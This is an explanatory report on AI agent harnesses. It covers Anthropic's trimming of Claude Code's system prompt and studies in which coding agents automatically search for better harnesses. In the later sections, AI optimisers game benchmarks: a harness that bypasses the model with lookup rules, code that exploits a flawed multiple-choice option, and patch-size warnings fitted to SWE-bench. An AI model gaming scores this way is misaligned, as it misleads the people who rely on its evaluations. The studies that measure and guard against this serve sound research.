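Martin (2026), in *Unhobbling agent harnesses*, tested the effect of a redundant instruction for Anthropic, using Claude Opus 5.5 on a toy support-desk benchmark of 44 tickets. Telling the model to look up the order again after every refund or escalation raised the average cost per ticket from 1.59 to 1.95 cents, about 23 percent, without improving results. In a separate test, having a second model review every tool call before it ran raised the cost from 1.81 to 3.42 cents, about 89 percent, without improving accuracy.

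The first increase is less certain than the second. Even without an added check, the cost differed by 14 percent between the two tests, so factors other than checking can change it by more than half of the 23 percent increase. The sample is also far too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The cost of mistakes also matters. The extra lookup costs about a third of a cent, so if a wrong refund costs a shop $20, the lookup pays for itself by preventing one wrong refund in about every 5,500 tickets. A test with 44 tickets would almost never catch an error that rare. Martin's result is a good reason to question old checks on routine work, but it doesn't justify removing them where errors are expensive.

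OpenAI has found that cutting old text from system prompts can also improve a model's work. Its guide for GPT-5.6, quoted by Willison, reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent in a sample of internal coding runs and cut costs by 33 to 67 percent.

### The 80 percent cut in Claude Code's prompt

In the same period, Anthropic made its largest reported deletion, removing over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Shihipar reports the change in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (24 July 2026) and says it came "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations."

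The rule on code comments shows what changed. In the old prompt, Anthropic told the model to "default to writing no comments" and keep any comment to one short line. This was wrong for projects with detailed documentation, but Anthropic accepted that because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. The rule could also conflict with users' instructions. In transcripts of its own staff's sessions, Anthropic found single requests that contained instructions both to document the code as appropriate and not to add comments. In the new prompt, Anthropic tells the model to write code that reads like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom."

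Some of the text deleted from the prompt moved elsewhere. The instructions for code review and verification became skill files, and the agent now has to search for the full definitions of some tools before using them. Other text was deleted because newer models do worse with it. Shihipar found that examples confined these models to solutions like the ones shown. So the 80 percent cut doesn't mean that 80 percent of the know-how in the prompt had become unnecessary.

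The claim is also limited to "coding evaluations". Wu told Willison that the team mainly measures whether Claude, given a complete task description and the full codebase, makes the right decisions, fixes the bug and passes the tests. Users complain about behaviour that these evaluations miss, such as stopping after two of five parts of a task to ask whether to continue. The team is building separate evaluations for these complaints, but they don't yet cover everything.

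*Delete your CLAUDE.md every six months* (Vonk, 2026) reports Boris Cherny's remark that the system prompt is there to make the product behave as people expect, and that the model is slightly more intelligent without it. Some of the tools serve the same purpose. Anthropic has removed Claude Code's dedicated search tools because the model can search from the command line, but it keeps the file-editing tool because new users like to see and approve each change.

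### Rewritten for each model

Claude Code's prompt shrank and then grew again across three successive models, although it should have shrunk each time if models simply needed less and less instruction. Chen Cheng captured the prompts and counted 15,225 characters for Opus 4.7, 4,467 for Opus 4.8 and 7,694 for Opus 5. The Opus 5 prompt was 72 percent longer than the one for Opus 4.8 but still about half as long as the one for Opus 4.7.

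These counts don't match a cut of "over 80%", which would leave at most about 3,000 of the 15,225 characters. To leave Opus 5's 7,694 characters, the original would have needed more than 38,000. Anthropic may have started from a longer version or counted text that the captures leave out. The second explanation is plausible because 7,694 characters is only about 2,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the instructions and tool descriptions that Liu and Han found Claude Code sending at every step. Anthropic hasn't published a line count or a before-and-after comparison, so the exact size of the cut is unverified. The growth from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 doesn't depend on that figure.

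Anthropic's guide for Opus 5 suggests why the prompt might have grown. It tells developers to remove the old checking instructions but offers new ones to curb long replies, announcements of every step, overlong documents, unrequested work, and too much delegation to subagents. Claude Code also adds its own instruction about delegation when it runs Opus 5. Three months earlier, the problem had been too little delegation, and Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* included a sample instruction to "spawn multiple subagents in the same turn" when a job has many separate items.

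OpenAI's models have their own quirks. In April 2026, Willison quoted a rule from the Codex prompt for GPT-5.5 that barred the model from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI advises developers to revisit instructions such as "be concise", because the model already writes more briefly.

Some deleted instructions come back. In September 2025 Anthropic cut a section that included an instruction to mimic the existing code's style, and in July 2026 it added a similar rule on matching the surrounding code. The September release loosened the rules on style but tightened those on actions that are hard to undo. It expanded the rules for git, the program that records a project's history, from one line to seven, including a ban on destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

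This looks much more like rewriting for each model than a steady decline. The prompts for the strongest models are now shorter, but Wu said that older models still get the full text and that every model has its own prompt. Anthropic publishes nine prompting guides, five of which cover progress updates to the user. Forecasts about particular features haven't been reliable either. A transcript of Cherny's February podcast appearance (hoctroviet, 2026) opens with talk that plan mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it edits anything, might be unnecessary "in a month." In November, Anthropic's changelog still listed adjustments to how the agent leaves plan mode.

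Anthropic does this rewriting for most users. Its staff treat the prompt as a critical part of the product, and a named owner must approve changes. Companies that build their own agents with their own prompts have to do the rewriting themselves. In its guide, Anthropic tells them to add the delegation instruction for Opus 5, and their last round of tuning may work against the new model. They have to keep relearning what users of a vendor's harness can leave to the vendor.

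### Cleaning up a user's own files

The same problem affects the user harness. Hashimoto's practice of adding a fix after every mistake makes files grow, and it includes no step for removing anything. Vonk's two instruction files for Claude Code had reached 413 lines and about 5,100 words, and he had never removed a line from the one for his website.

Anthropic has started to automate the cleanup of instruction files. In the week of 6 July 2026, it turned /doctor into a full check of a user's setup, and later that month recommended it for trimming instruction and skill files. A more specialised version, /doctor prompt-audit, looks for instructions written for older models, references to files that don't exist, and files that contradict each other. It proposes edits and makes them only if the user agrees. In December, Martin presented two commands, harness-audit and prompt-audit, for finding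 and fixing outdated parts of the agents developers build.

An audit can easily detect a missing file, and Anthropic knows its older models' habits better than anyone. It's harder for software to determine whether a team still wants an odd-looking rule, which is a good reason to ask the team before editing it.

Cherny gave more drastic advice on stage at the startup investor Y Combinator in late July 2026, telling users to delete their CLAUDE.md, skill files and hooks every six months. Vonk describes the method Cherny uses on Claude Code's own prompt. He deletes everything at once, does real work, watches where the model fails, and restores a line only when the same failure keeps happening. On the February podcast, he had more mildly advised users to start afresh if their CLAUDE.md was bloated. According to Traces' *Summary* of that episode, his personal file had just two lines, but everything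 else was in a project file that his whole team maintained.

Rajasekaran had less success when cutting the long-build harness back radically in an early attempt. The reduced version didn't match the original's results, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one component at a time worked better. That harness handled jobs at the limit of what the model could do, where losing a useful part shows up quickly but can be hard to trace. Deleting everything at once is probably safer for a file of small corrections on easier work.

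The Product Compass describes a user who applied the half of Cherny's method that restores instructions, and ended up with more text. The user wrote a rule each time Opus 5 repeated a failure, and after two weeks had kept eight blocks of instructions, including one telling the model not to ask permission for obvious decisions.

Vonk followed only part of the advice. He kept the facts about his project, such as file paths and which check blocks what, because the model can't infer them, and marked his corrections of the model's behaviour as candidates for deletion. He also kept the automated checks that an article must pass before he publishes it. He points out that Anthropic gains when users give up their own written instructions and rely on default behaviour that they can't inspect and that may change with the next release.

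Cherny's method is also likely to miss rare failures. A week of ordinary work will show whether the model writes too many comments, but probably not whether it would delete a shared branch. A hook that prevents such a deletion may look useless for months. To remove such a hook safely, a team needs tests that include these rare cases. Wu said Anthropic had considered offering tools for building tests, but that the main obstacle for customers is the skill needed to write a good evaluation.

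## How software searches for better prompts and harnesses

Boris Cherny's delete-and-restore method for Claude Code's prompt is a search done by hand. A program can repeat such a cycle far more often than a person can, if it has a way to score the work. In *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026) expect such searches to let people adapt an agent to a new field with "no human harness engineering at all." They describe an inner loop that improves a harness and an outer loop that improves the inner loop, but report no experiments. Other teams have run such searches, and the third premise depends partly on how well those worked.

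### From editing prompts to editing programs

The early methods mostly edited text. OPRO (2023) gives a model earlier prompts and their scores and has it propose a better one. DSPy, from the same year, tunes the prompts in programs that call a model at several points and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. GEPA (2025) adds a diagnostic step in which a model reads the record of a run and writes feedback on it. An evolutionary algorithm then uses that feedback to produce the next generation of prompts.

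A search that can only edit prompts will miss many useful changes. For instance, Trivedy's hook against stopping too early is code, so rewording a prompt would not have produced it. ADAS, from 2024, was an early attempt to search over code instead. In it, a model programs new agents, building on the ones it has already found.

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meta-Harness* that earlier methods also gave the model too little information. They estimate that each step supplied about 2,000 tokens in OPRO and 8,000 in GEPA, while testing a single harness can produce 10 million. They instead had an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, propose new harnesses. The agent has a folder with the code, scores and traces (full records of what the model did on each task) for every harness tried so far. It searches these files as a programmer would, and in the most demanding setting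 it read a median of 82 of them before each proposal. Lee and colleagues think this became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents got good enough.

The traces made a large difference. On a text classification problem, the best harness reached 56.7 percent accuracy when the agent could read them and 41.3 percent when it had only the code and scores. Adding written summaries of the runs to the code and scores didn't help.

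### The search loop

The systems differ in detail, but most of them do something like this:

1. Run the model in a starting harness on a set of tasks, called the search set, and store the scores and traces.
2. Choose one of the harnesses tried so far to build on.
3. Have a coding agent read the scores and traces, work out why tasks failed, and edit the harness.
4. Run the edited harness on tasks from the search set.
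5. Keep the edit if the score improves. Otherwise drop it, but save the record so that the agent can learn from the failure.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.
7. Submit the harness with the best score, and run it on held-out tasks that played no part in the search.

Lee and colleagues write the goal of the search in symbols, roughly as follows:

H_best = arg max_H E[ r(τ, x) ], where x ∼ X and τ ∼ p_M(H, x)

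Here H is a harness, M is the model, which stays fixed, and x is one of the tasks X that the agent might face. The trace τ is what happens when the model attempts x in harness H. Because models act partly at random, p_M(H, x) gives the probability of each possible trace. The reward r scores the trace, for example 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. E means the average over tasks and traces, and "arg max" picks the harness with the highest average reward.

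Nobody can compute this average, because X includes tasks that nobody has collected. The search estimates it with the average on the search set. A harness can raise that estimate by suiting those particular tasks, which is why step 7 needs different ones. The reward r must also be defined before the search begins. Seong and colleagues define a task as an instruction plus a checklist of success criteria, so somebody has to decide what success means before even their fully automatic loop can start.

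### Two searches on Terminal-Bench

For coding, Lee and colleagues started the search from two existing hand-built harnesses for Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. With Opus 4.6, the resulting harness solved 76.4 percent of the 89 tasks, compared with 74.7 percent for Terminus-KIRA and 58.0 percent for Claude Code. One hand-built agent, ForgeCode, ranked higher publicly at 81.8 percent, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce its score from the published code. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, their harness scored 37.6 percent, compared with 35.5 percent for the best earlier one.

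The leads over the best reproducible human work are only one or two tasks out of 89, less than the score can change when the same agent is rerun. Lee and colleagues also searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, arguing that the benchmark is too small to split and that human competitors tune on it too. They showed that a search can take excellent human work on a benchmark and roughly match it or slightly improve on it.

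*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with a harness that had only one tool, for running shell commands. One agent condenses the traces into reports, and another uses them to edit the harness. Each edit comes with a written prediction of which tasks it will fix and which it might break. The system checks these predictions in the next round and reverts edits that didn't work. The editing agent can't change the scoring program, the choice of model or the reasoning settings, since changing any of these would be an easy way to cheat.

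Ten rounds of search, which took about 32 hours, raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7 to 77.0 percent. The same model scored 71.9 percent in OpenAI's Codex, a major commercial harness. Lin and colleagues tuned on all 89 tasks and reported the best of their ten rounds, so the actual lead over Codex is probably smaller than five points. Still, the search started from a bare shell and produced a harness at least as good as Codex.

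The recorded predictions show how well the editing agent understood its own changes. About 34 percent of the tasks it expected to fix did get fixed, five times the rate for random guesses. It was much worse at predicting damage, and foresaw only 11 percent of the tasks its edits broke. The system therefore has to rerun the tasks after each round of edits, and those runs are the main expense.

### Searching over settings

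A narrower kind of search looks for the best combination of settings without changing the code. Sengupta and Wang (2026), at the bank JP Morgan Chase, did this in *HARBOR* with a Python version of Codex that has optional features they could switch on and off. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict which untested combination is most worth testing. To save money, their system tries most combinations on a small subset of tasks first.

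Before that, they had tuned the settings by hand on Terminal-Bench 2 with GPT-5.4-nano, a very small model. It solved 15 of 89 tasks with every optional feature off and 17 with five of them on. The score fell to 13 when they added a step in which the model reviews its answer before submitting it, and to 12 when they replaced that step with three other published techniques. Most of the changes the model made on review turned a correct answer into a wrong one, although the same kind of review had helped a stronger model, Claude Sonnet. This counts against the second premise, because even a seemingly general practice like checking your work before finishing helps only a model that can tell good work from bad.

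The automatic search chose two features and solved 17 tasks, the same as the best manual setting. Sengupta and Wang estimate the noise at about three tasks either way, so the search showed no clear gain over leaving everything off. The search did uncover features that had never worked. One was supposed to carry lessons from task to task, but the benchmark deleted its memory after each one. Four rounds of manual tuning had missed this because it wasn't visible in the scores alone.

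Sengupta and Wang see much more room for improvement through search, because 81 of the 89 tasks were solved by at least one of their configurations. Much of that total is probably luck, since a task with a 15 percent chance of being solved on each run has an 80 percent chance of being solved at least once in ten runs.

### HarnessOpt-Bench

These teams each chose their own tasks, starting harness and budget, so their results are hard to compare. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) fixes all three and compares how well different models carry out the search. The paper is from Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations.

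Five models did the optimising: Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in its Sol and Terra versions, and Kimi K3. Each worked in three coding harnesses: OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent and the model developer's own harness. The four tasks were answering questions about business documents (OfficeQA), researching questions in a fixed collection of texts (BrowseComp-Plus), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) and general assistant questions (GAIA). Each combination had three runs, for a total of 180.

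In every run, the optimiser receives a small harness that Ursekar and colleagues deliberately left untuned. The one for OfficeQA has about 130 lines of code and three tools, and the one for GAIA doesn't work at all. A cheaper model, fixed for each task, runs inside this harness. The optimiser can see everything that happens on a development set, but only the overall score on a validation set. The test set stays hidden until the optimiser submits one final candidate, which the server then runs three times.

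The budget allows 100 evaluations on each of the two visible sets, but together those evaluations can run no more cases than four full passes through the set. Terminal-Bench has 17 development and 36 validation tasks, so the limits are 68 and 144 attempts. The budget also caps the tokens used by the model inside the harness, but doesn't limit the optimiser's own thinking.

Ursekar and colleagues report results as normalised gain:

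g = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the optimiser achieved, and it is negative if the harness got worse. On Terminal-Bench the starting harness scored 0.241, which left 0.759 to gain. The best optimiser had a gain of 0.28, which adds about 0.21 (0.28 × 0.759) to the starting score, so its harnesses averaged about 0.45. The table shows scores calculated this way for all four tasks, along with the score of the best of five existing harnesses that Ursekar and colleagues ran unmodified.

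| Task | Starting score | Best gain | Resulting score | Best existing harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 0.341 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.734 (mini-SWE-agent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.462 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.701 (mini-SWE-agent) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.241 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.607 (OpenCode) |
| GAIA | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.508 (OpenHands) |

The best searches, chosen from fifteen combinations of model and coding harness, beat existing harnesses on the two question-answering tasks but lost on the other two, including the only one that resembles a programmer's work. Only Opus 5 and, in one case, Kimi K3 matched or beat the best existing harness on any task. A developer who needed a terminal agent for this model would have done much better using OpenCode than running any of these searches.

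Some of the gains also came from test-time scaling, which means using more computation on each task to get better results. In one of the OfficeQA runs behind the gain of 0.67, Opus 5 made the harness attempt each question several times in parallel and merge the answers. Opus 5 tried versions with three to six attempts. Across the optimisers, harnesses with larger gains used more tokens on every task except BrowseComp-Plus.

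Other changes were real engineering. In BrowseComp-Plus, the original search tool showed the model only the first 512 words of each document. One question asked for the title of a 1980s television episode, and the answer was deep inside a blog post that began with *The Sound of Music*. The model never opened the post and guessed wrong in all three attempts. Opus 5 changed the tool to also show the best-matching passage, and the model then answered correctly in all three attempts. An experienced search engineer would probably have suggested the same change, which is good evidence that software can rediscover this kind of general know-how.

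Optimisers that spent more of their actions reading evaluation results tended to achieve smaller gains, and only 7 of the 180 runs included a request for full traces. These results seem to contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that traces are essential, but the correlation may only reflect differences between the models. Opus 5, the strongest optimiser, spent about 1 percent of its actions reading results, while GPT-5.6 Terra, the weakest, spent about 6 percent. Lee and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about traces because it removed them and kept the model the same.

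### Better optimisers, and stronger harnesses to start from

Newer models are better at turning a poor harness into a decent one. Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive releases from each of two model families, covering the eight months to July 2026 and ending with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In every series, the last release beat the first, and at least three of the four steps from one release to the next were improvements. They ran this comparison on OfficeQA and GAIA with the weak starting harnesses, so it doesn't show whether newer models are also better at improving a good harness.

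Improving a good harness was much harder. On two of the tasks, Ursekar and colleagues repeated the whole comparison from three starting harnesses. The table gives averages over all the optimisers.

| Task and starting harness | Starting score | Average gain | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, non-working stub | 0 | 0.309 | 0.31 |
| Terminal-Bench, simple shell loop | 0.241 | 0.132 | 0.34 |
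| Terminal-Bench, OpenCode | 0.380 | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| GAIA, non-working stub | 0 | 0.310 | 0.31 |
| GAIA, OpenCode | 0.475 | 0.163 | 0.56 |
| GAIA, working research agent | 0.596 | 0.023 | 0.61 |

The standard release of OpenCode scored 0.607 on Terminal-Bench in the earlier comparison, but the version used as the starting harness here scored 0.380 on the same tasks with the same model. Ursekar and colleagues built this version from source and connected it to the model through a generic client, which made it slower. It timed out on 45 of 111 attempts, compared with 9 for the standard release, and timeouts count as failures.

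Perhaps the gains nearly disappear because a good harness leaves little to improve. That would support the argument that expertise in building harnesses will lose its value, because a human expert would have little to add either. It would also fit the finding that strong models do about as well in a minimal harness as in an elaborate one. Alternatively, the searches may miss many possible improvements, in which case good engineers still have an advantage over automated search.

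The slow build of OpenCode is evidence for the second explanation. The same model scores 0.607 on these tasks with the standard release, so a gain of about 0.37 was possible, but the optimisers gained an average of 0.019. Part of the difference may come from code they couldn't change, since the benchmark fixes how a harness connects to it. But the final scores also support the second explanation. If the searches found every available improvement, they would reach about the same score from any starting harness. On GAIA they reached 0.31 from the stub and 0.61 from the research agent, so about half of the higher score depended on somebody having supplied a good harness at the start.

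These searches were short, though, and more than half of the 180 main runs used up their allowance of test cases on at least one set. They might have made more progress with a larger allowance. Some searches also did better than the averages suggest. Working in Claude Code, Opus 5 raised the GAIA research agent's score from 0.596 to about 0.67, while GPT-5.6 Terra on average lowered it.

### Searches that beat hand-built harnesses

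Longer searches have since done better against human work. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent 15 attempts to improve a harness for each of six benchmarks. With GPT-5.4-mini, the selected harness solved 75.4 percent of 200 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 68.7 percent for the same model in Codex and 65.3 percent in Claude Code. Across all six benchmarks, the selected harnesses averaged 69.5 percent, while Codex, the best of the hand-built harnesses, averaged 64.8 percent. The selected harnesses cost about ten cents per task to run, and the hand-built ones cost two to three times as much.

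Hong and colleagues' main addition is in step 2 of the loop, choosing which harness to build on. They pick from the five best so far, because always continuing from the highest scorer can leave a search stuck making small changes to one design. They give most of the weight to high scores, but 35 percent to harnesses that the search has rarely built on. With either preference alone, the search reached only 68 to 69 percent on SWE-bench Verified, as did Meta-Harness with the same number of attempts.

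The starting harness had scored 67.1, so three of the four searches gained less than two points and one gained eight. The selection rule may explain the difference, but so may luck, because the reported margins of error cover repeated runs of a finished harness, not repeated searches. The first change that the winning search kept also needs checking, because it retrieves information from the repository's history, which can contain the fix that a benchmark asks for.

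The search also improved harnesses that were already good. On three of the benchmarks, Hong and colleagues also started from the OpenHands agent and reached an average of 62.6 percent, compared with 56.3 percent for unmodified OpenHands. This is evidence against the idea that human engineers have already found most of the possible improvements.

However, Codex and Claude Code are general products, and a harness tailored to one benchmark should beat them. Terminus-KIRA is a better comparison because human experts built it specifically for Terminal-Bench. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the paper's own automated search on 40 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, using Opus 4.6. The search tests each edit on a small batch of tasks and, if the edit helps, on a separate development set. The agent must choose from a list of edit types, because otherwise it mostly rewrites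 prompts. The search started from Terminus 2, which scored 40.0 percent, and reached 50.0 percent, compared with 47.5 for Terminus-KIRA, 43.3 for Meta-Harness and 42.5 for GEPA.

The lead over Terminus-KIRA is one task out of 40, so this is a draw. But the search hadn't seen these tasks, while the competing specialists may have tuned on them. Search has now matched good human work on benchmarks with automatic scoring, but there isn't much evidence yet that it clearly beats experts who put the same effort into the same benchmark.

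Software can also search for cheaper harnesses. In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker Nvidia had agents look for ways to reduce the number of tokens used by Pi, a harness that already scored well above Codex on their test. The agents tried 152 ideas in more than 3,000 runs, and four changes survived. One lets the model edit a file and run the tests in a single request instead of two. The researchers then used EdgeBench, a set of 51 long tasks they had kept out of the search because harnesses can overfit the tasks they are tuned on. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the cost fell by a third, from $1,339 to $894, and the average score fell from 44.8 to 42.0. This doesn't show that higher scores were impossible, since the search was for savings. Using just one of the four changes raised the score to 47.2, but Liu and colleagues picked that version as the best of several after seeing the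 results.

These searches require many graded attempts. Hong and colleagues ran up to 16 harnesses five times each on about 100 validation tasks, or up to about 8,000 attempts per benchmark. At ten cents an attempt, that would cost about $800, plus the cost of the agent that writes the edits. This is cheap compared with an engineer's time, and a toolmaker can spread the cost over all its customers. Tests to grade the attempts are harder to get. Liu and colleagues took 495 of their practice tasks from public GitHub projects, where programmers had already written tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. A team that wants to tune a harness to its own code needs a similar supply of tests.

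## Whether automatically found harnesses work on new tasks

A harness search can raise the score on its own tasks without finding a better way to work. The editing agent may have added rules that fit only those tasks, or made the model attempt each task several times, instead of fixing a real weakness. A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores will also often keep one that was high by luck. Only a real fix supports the third premise, because a rule that fits 50 benchmark tasks can't replace anyone's know-how on other work, and anybody can pay for extra attempts.

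### No gain on 34 unseen tasks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether automatically found harnesses work on new tasks. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which fixes 28 of the 89 tasks in the version that earlier searches used. They split the 89 tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing among the harnesses it produced and 34 for the final test. They ran Lin and colleagues' search without the component that looks up harnesses other people have already tuned for the benchmark.

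On the 34 test tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 63.3 to 64.5 percent, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4 to 53.0. The average was 63.2 percent both before and after the search.

Wang and colleagues read this as severe overfitting, but their other results suggest that the search found little improvement in the first place. When they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, the average success rate on a single attempt rose only from 67.6 to 69.7 percent. Lin and colleagues had gained more with GPT-5.4, but their search ran for twice as many rounds. A test on 34 tasks could also miss a real gain of a few percentage points.

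The paper also tested repeated sampling on the same budget, with the model attempting each task five times in an unchanged harness. When the model had to choose among its five answers without tests, it solved 72.3 percent of tasks, compared with 68.2 percent for a single attempt and 67.4 percent after a harness search that also had no tests. When tests were available and any passing attempt counted, repeated sampling solved 82.0 percent and the harness search solved 79.0 percent.

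The comparison shows that extra attempts alone could account for a search's higher score. It doesn't prove that a developer should prefer repeated sampling, which needs five attempts on every future task, whereas the search for a good harness only has to be run once.

### Long games

In long games, changing the harness helped much more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. Wang and colleagues compared an agent that could rewrite its own memory, tools and hooks during each game with one that could only refine its play in a fixed harness. Over 25 games, the agent that could rewrite its harness averaged 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 43.3 for the fixed harness. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the averages were 38.2 and 21.1. Both scores were about 80 percent higher than with the fixed harness. On five games from EdgeBench, the gain averaged 11 percent.

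The researchers suggest that games suit this method because games are hard and unfamiliar, and give detailed feedback throughout. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100 once it could write its own skills and tools. But the agent built each harness for a single game, so the result doesn't show whether that harness would help in another. The room for improvement may also disappear, since Claude Opus 5 has already achieved perfect scores on all 25 games using VISTA, the full version of the harness that these experiments started from.

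### Splitting a gain into its sources

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, developed a way to measure how much of a gain is real. Besides the original harness and the one the search produced, they score two more versions. The "scaled original" is the original harness with as much computation as the new one uses, for example through several attempts and a majority vote. The "cleaned" version is the new harness without its shortcuts: an AI agent reads the code, disables anything that exploits quirks of the benchmark, and a person reviews the changes. Writing S for the score, they calculate:

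- Extra computation = S(scaled original) − S(original)
- Overfitting = S(new) − S(cleaned)
- Remainder = S(cleaned) − S(scaled original)

These add up to the total gain, S(new) − S(original). The remainder is an upper bound on the real improvement, because the audit may miss some shortcuts.

Their most extreme case comes from ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household chores, such as cooling a tomato and putting it on a table. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, solved none of the 50 search games in the original harness. Claude Opus 4.8 then edited the harness, which grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and reached 100 percent, but the final version never calls Qwen. It extracts the object and destination from the task with fixed text patterns, uses a 47-entry table to look up where such objects usually are, and follows a recipe, such as going to the fridge if the task says "cool".

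A harness with no model calls uses no extra computation, so the scaled original is the same as the original and scores 0. Without the table and recipes, the new harness also drops to 0. Overfitting is therefore 100 − 0 = 100 points, and the other two parts are 0.

That harness still solved 93.3 percent of the held-out games, including types of chore not in the search set. Ding and colleagues think Opus 4.8 had already learned enough about the benchmark to write rules for unseen games. A nearly free program that works 93 percent of the time would be useful to someone who needed exactly these chores done. But we can't learn from it how to get better work out of a model, and a held-out test from the same benchmark didn't reveal this.

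LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test, contains another shortcut. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, the right answer is the option stating that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. All three search methods in the study found this pattern. One wrote code to select that option, another made it the default in a skill file, and the third added an instruction to the prompt. The same flaw appears in 53 of the 124 held-out questions. With one small model, the new harness got all 53 right but only 22 of the other 71.

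Ding and colleagues examined 25 combinations of search method, model and benchmark. Of these, 21 showed statistically significant gains on the search set. On average, overfitting accounted for 54 percent of the gain and extra computation for 14 percent. In 14 of the 21 combinations, the two together accounted for more than half of the gain.

### The coding benchmark as a partial exception

These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Across the five significant gains on SWE-bench Verified, overfitting averages 5 percent and extra computation 6 percent, compared with 69 and 17 percent across the 16 significant gains on the other benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified uses real bug reports from different projects, which offer fewer shortcuts than text games or a flawed quiz.

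One of the coding harnesses, built for the small model Qwen3-4B, contained both generally useful edits and edits fitted to the benchmark. The search added a message that alerts the model when an editing command has changed no file, which would help on any codebase. It also added a warning whenever a patch adds 12 or more lines or deletes 8 or more, because the fixes in SWE-bench are usually short. That warning would do harm on a job that needs a large change.

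A large remainder doesn't guarantee a useful harness. With two of the Qwen models, the audit found no overfitting or extra computation, yet the new harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Their gains on the search set were only 4 and 6 tasks out of 48. The significance test doesn't account for the search picking the best of many noisy scores, so luck is a likely explanation for these gains.

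Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the study, gained nothing on SWE-bench. It probably solved most of the tasks already, since they take a person less than an hour. This fits the earlier finding that strong models need little help from a harness to fix bugs. On LiveMath, the same search method raised its score by 49 points, all through the flawed option.

Testing candidates on a separate validation set is the standard protection against overfitting, and on SWE-bench it raised held-out scores by an average of 8.5 points. But across all four benchmarks, it made the held-out result worse in 6 of 16 cases. It also can't catch flaws that every part of a benchmark shares, which *Bad Genius* (2026) calls benchmark-wide shortcuts. The paper proposes checking whether a gain persists on altered but still valid versions of the tasks. Searching for longer can also hurt. In *EMHO* (2026), which optimises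 harnesses for agents that navigate and handle objects, later rounds sometimes kept raising the search score while held-out performance stalled or fell.

### Searches designed to generalise

Several teams have tried to keep a harness search from overfitting to the tasks it uses. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bars the editing agent from mentioning a particular task, test or private function, and from writing code that reacts to words found only in certain tasks. Before each edit, the agent must check the change against the question, "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?"

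They searched on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and tested on the other 450. The rule alone raised GPT-5.4's score on the held-out tasks from 51.6 to 58.4 percent. They then asked the model to report what had hindered it after each failure and gave these reports to the editing agent. This raised the search score from 62 to 66 percent but lowered the held-out score to 55.8, so choosing by search score alone would have kept the worse harness. Editing code and written guidance separately, then merging the useful parts, raised the held-out score to 60.4, compared with 54.7 for Lin and colleagues' method.

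A gain of 40 tasks out of 450 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the held-out tasks come from the same twelve projects, and the researchers switched off the model's reasoning. In Hong and colleagues' tests on this benchmark, even the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better in ordinary Codex. With reasoning on, the model might have made some of the same gain without the new harness.

A harder test is to search for a harness on one benchmark and test it on another. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four earlier methods on a set of legal tasks. All four raised scores on held-out legal tasks by similar amounts. On three other office-work benchmarks, the best method raised the average score by about 1 point, and two methods produced harnesses that did worse than the one they started from.

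The paper's own method limits how many changes each round can combine, rejects benchmark-specific edits before testing them, and accepts higher token use only for a clear gain. It had the smallest gain on the tasks used to search for the harness, 1.1 points, but raised the average on the other three benchmarks from 39.7 to 43.6. In coding, a harness found by searching on Terminal-Bench with Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.0 points on that benchmark and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified.

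Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, mixed five benchmarks in every round, so that a trick that worked on only one of them would help less overall. The same model did the tasks and edited the harness, which started as 49 lines of code. On held-out tasks, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gained about 5 points on average, which put them level with Claude Code and Codex. Xu repeated the GPT-5.6 Sol search three times and got almost the same result, a check that most of these studies lack.

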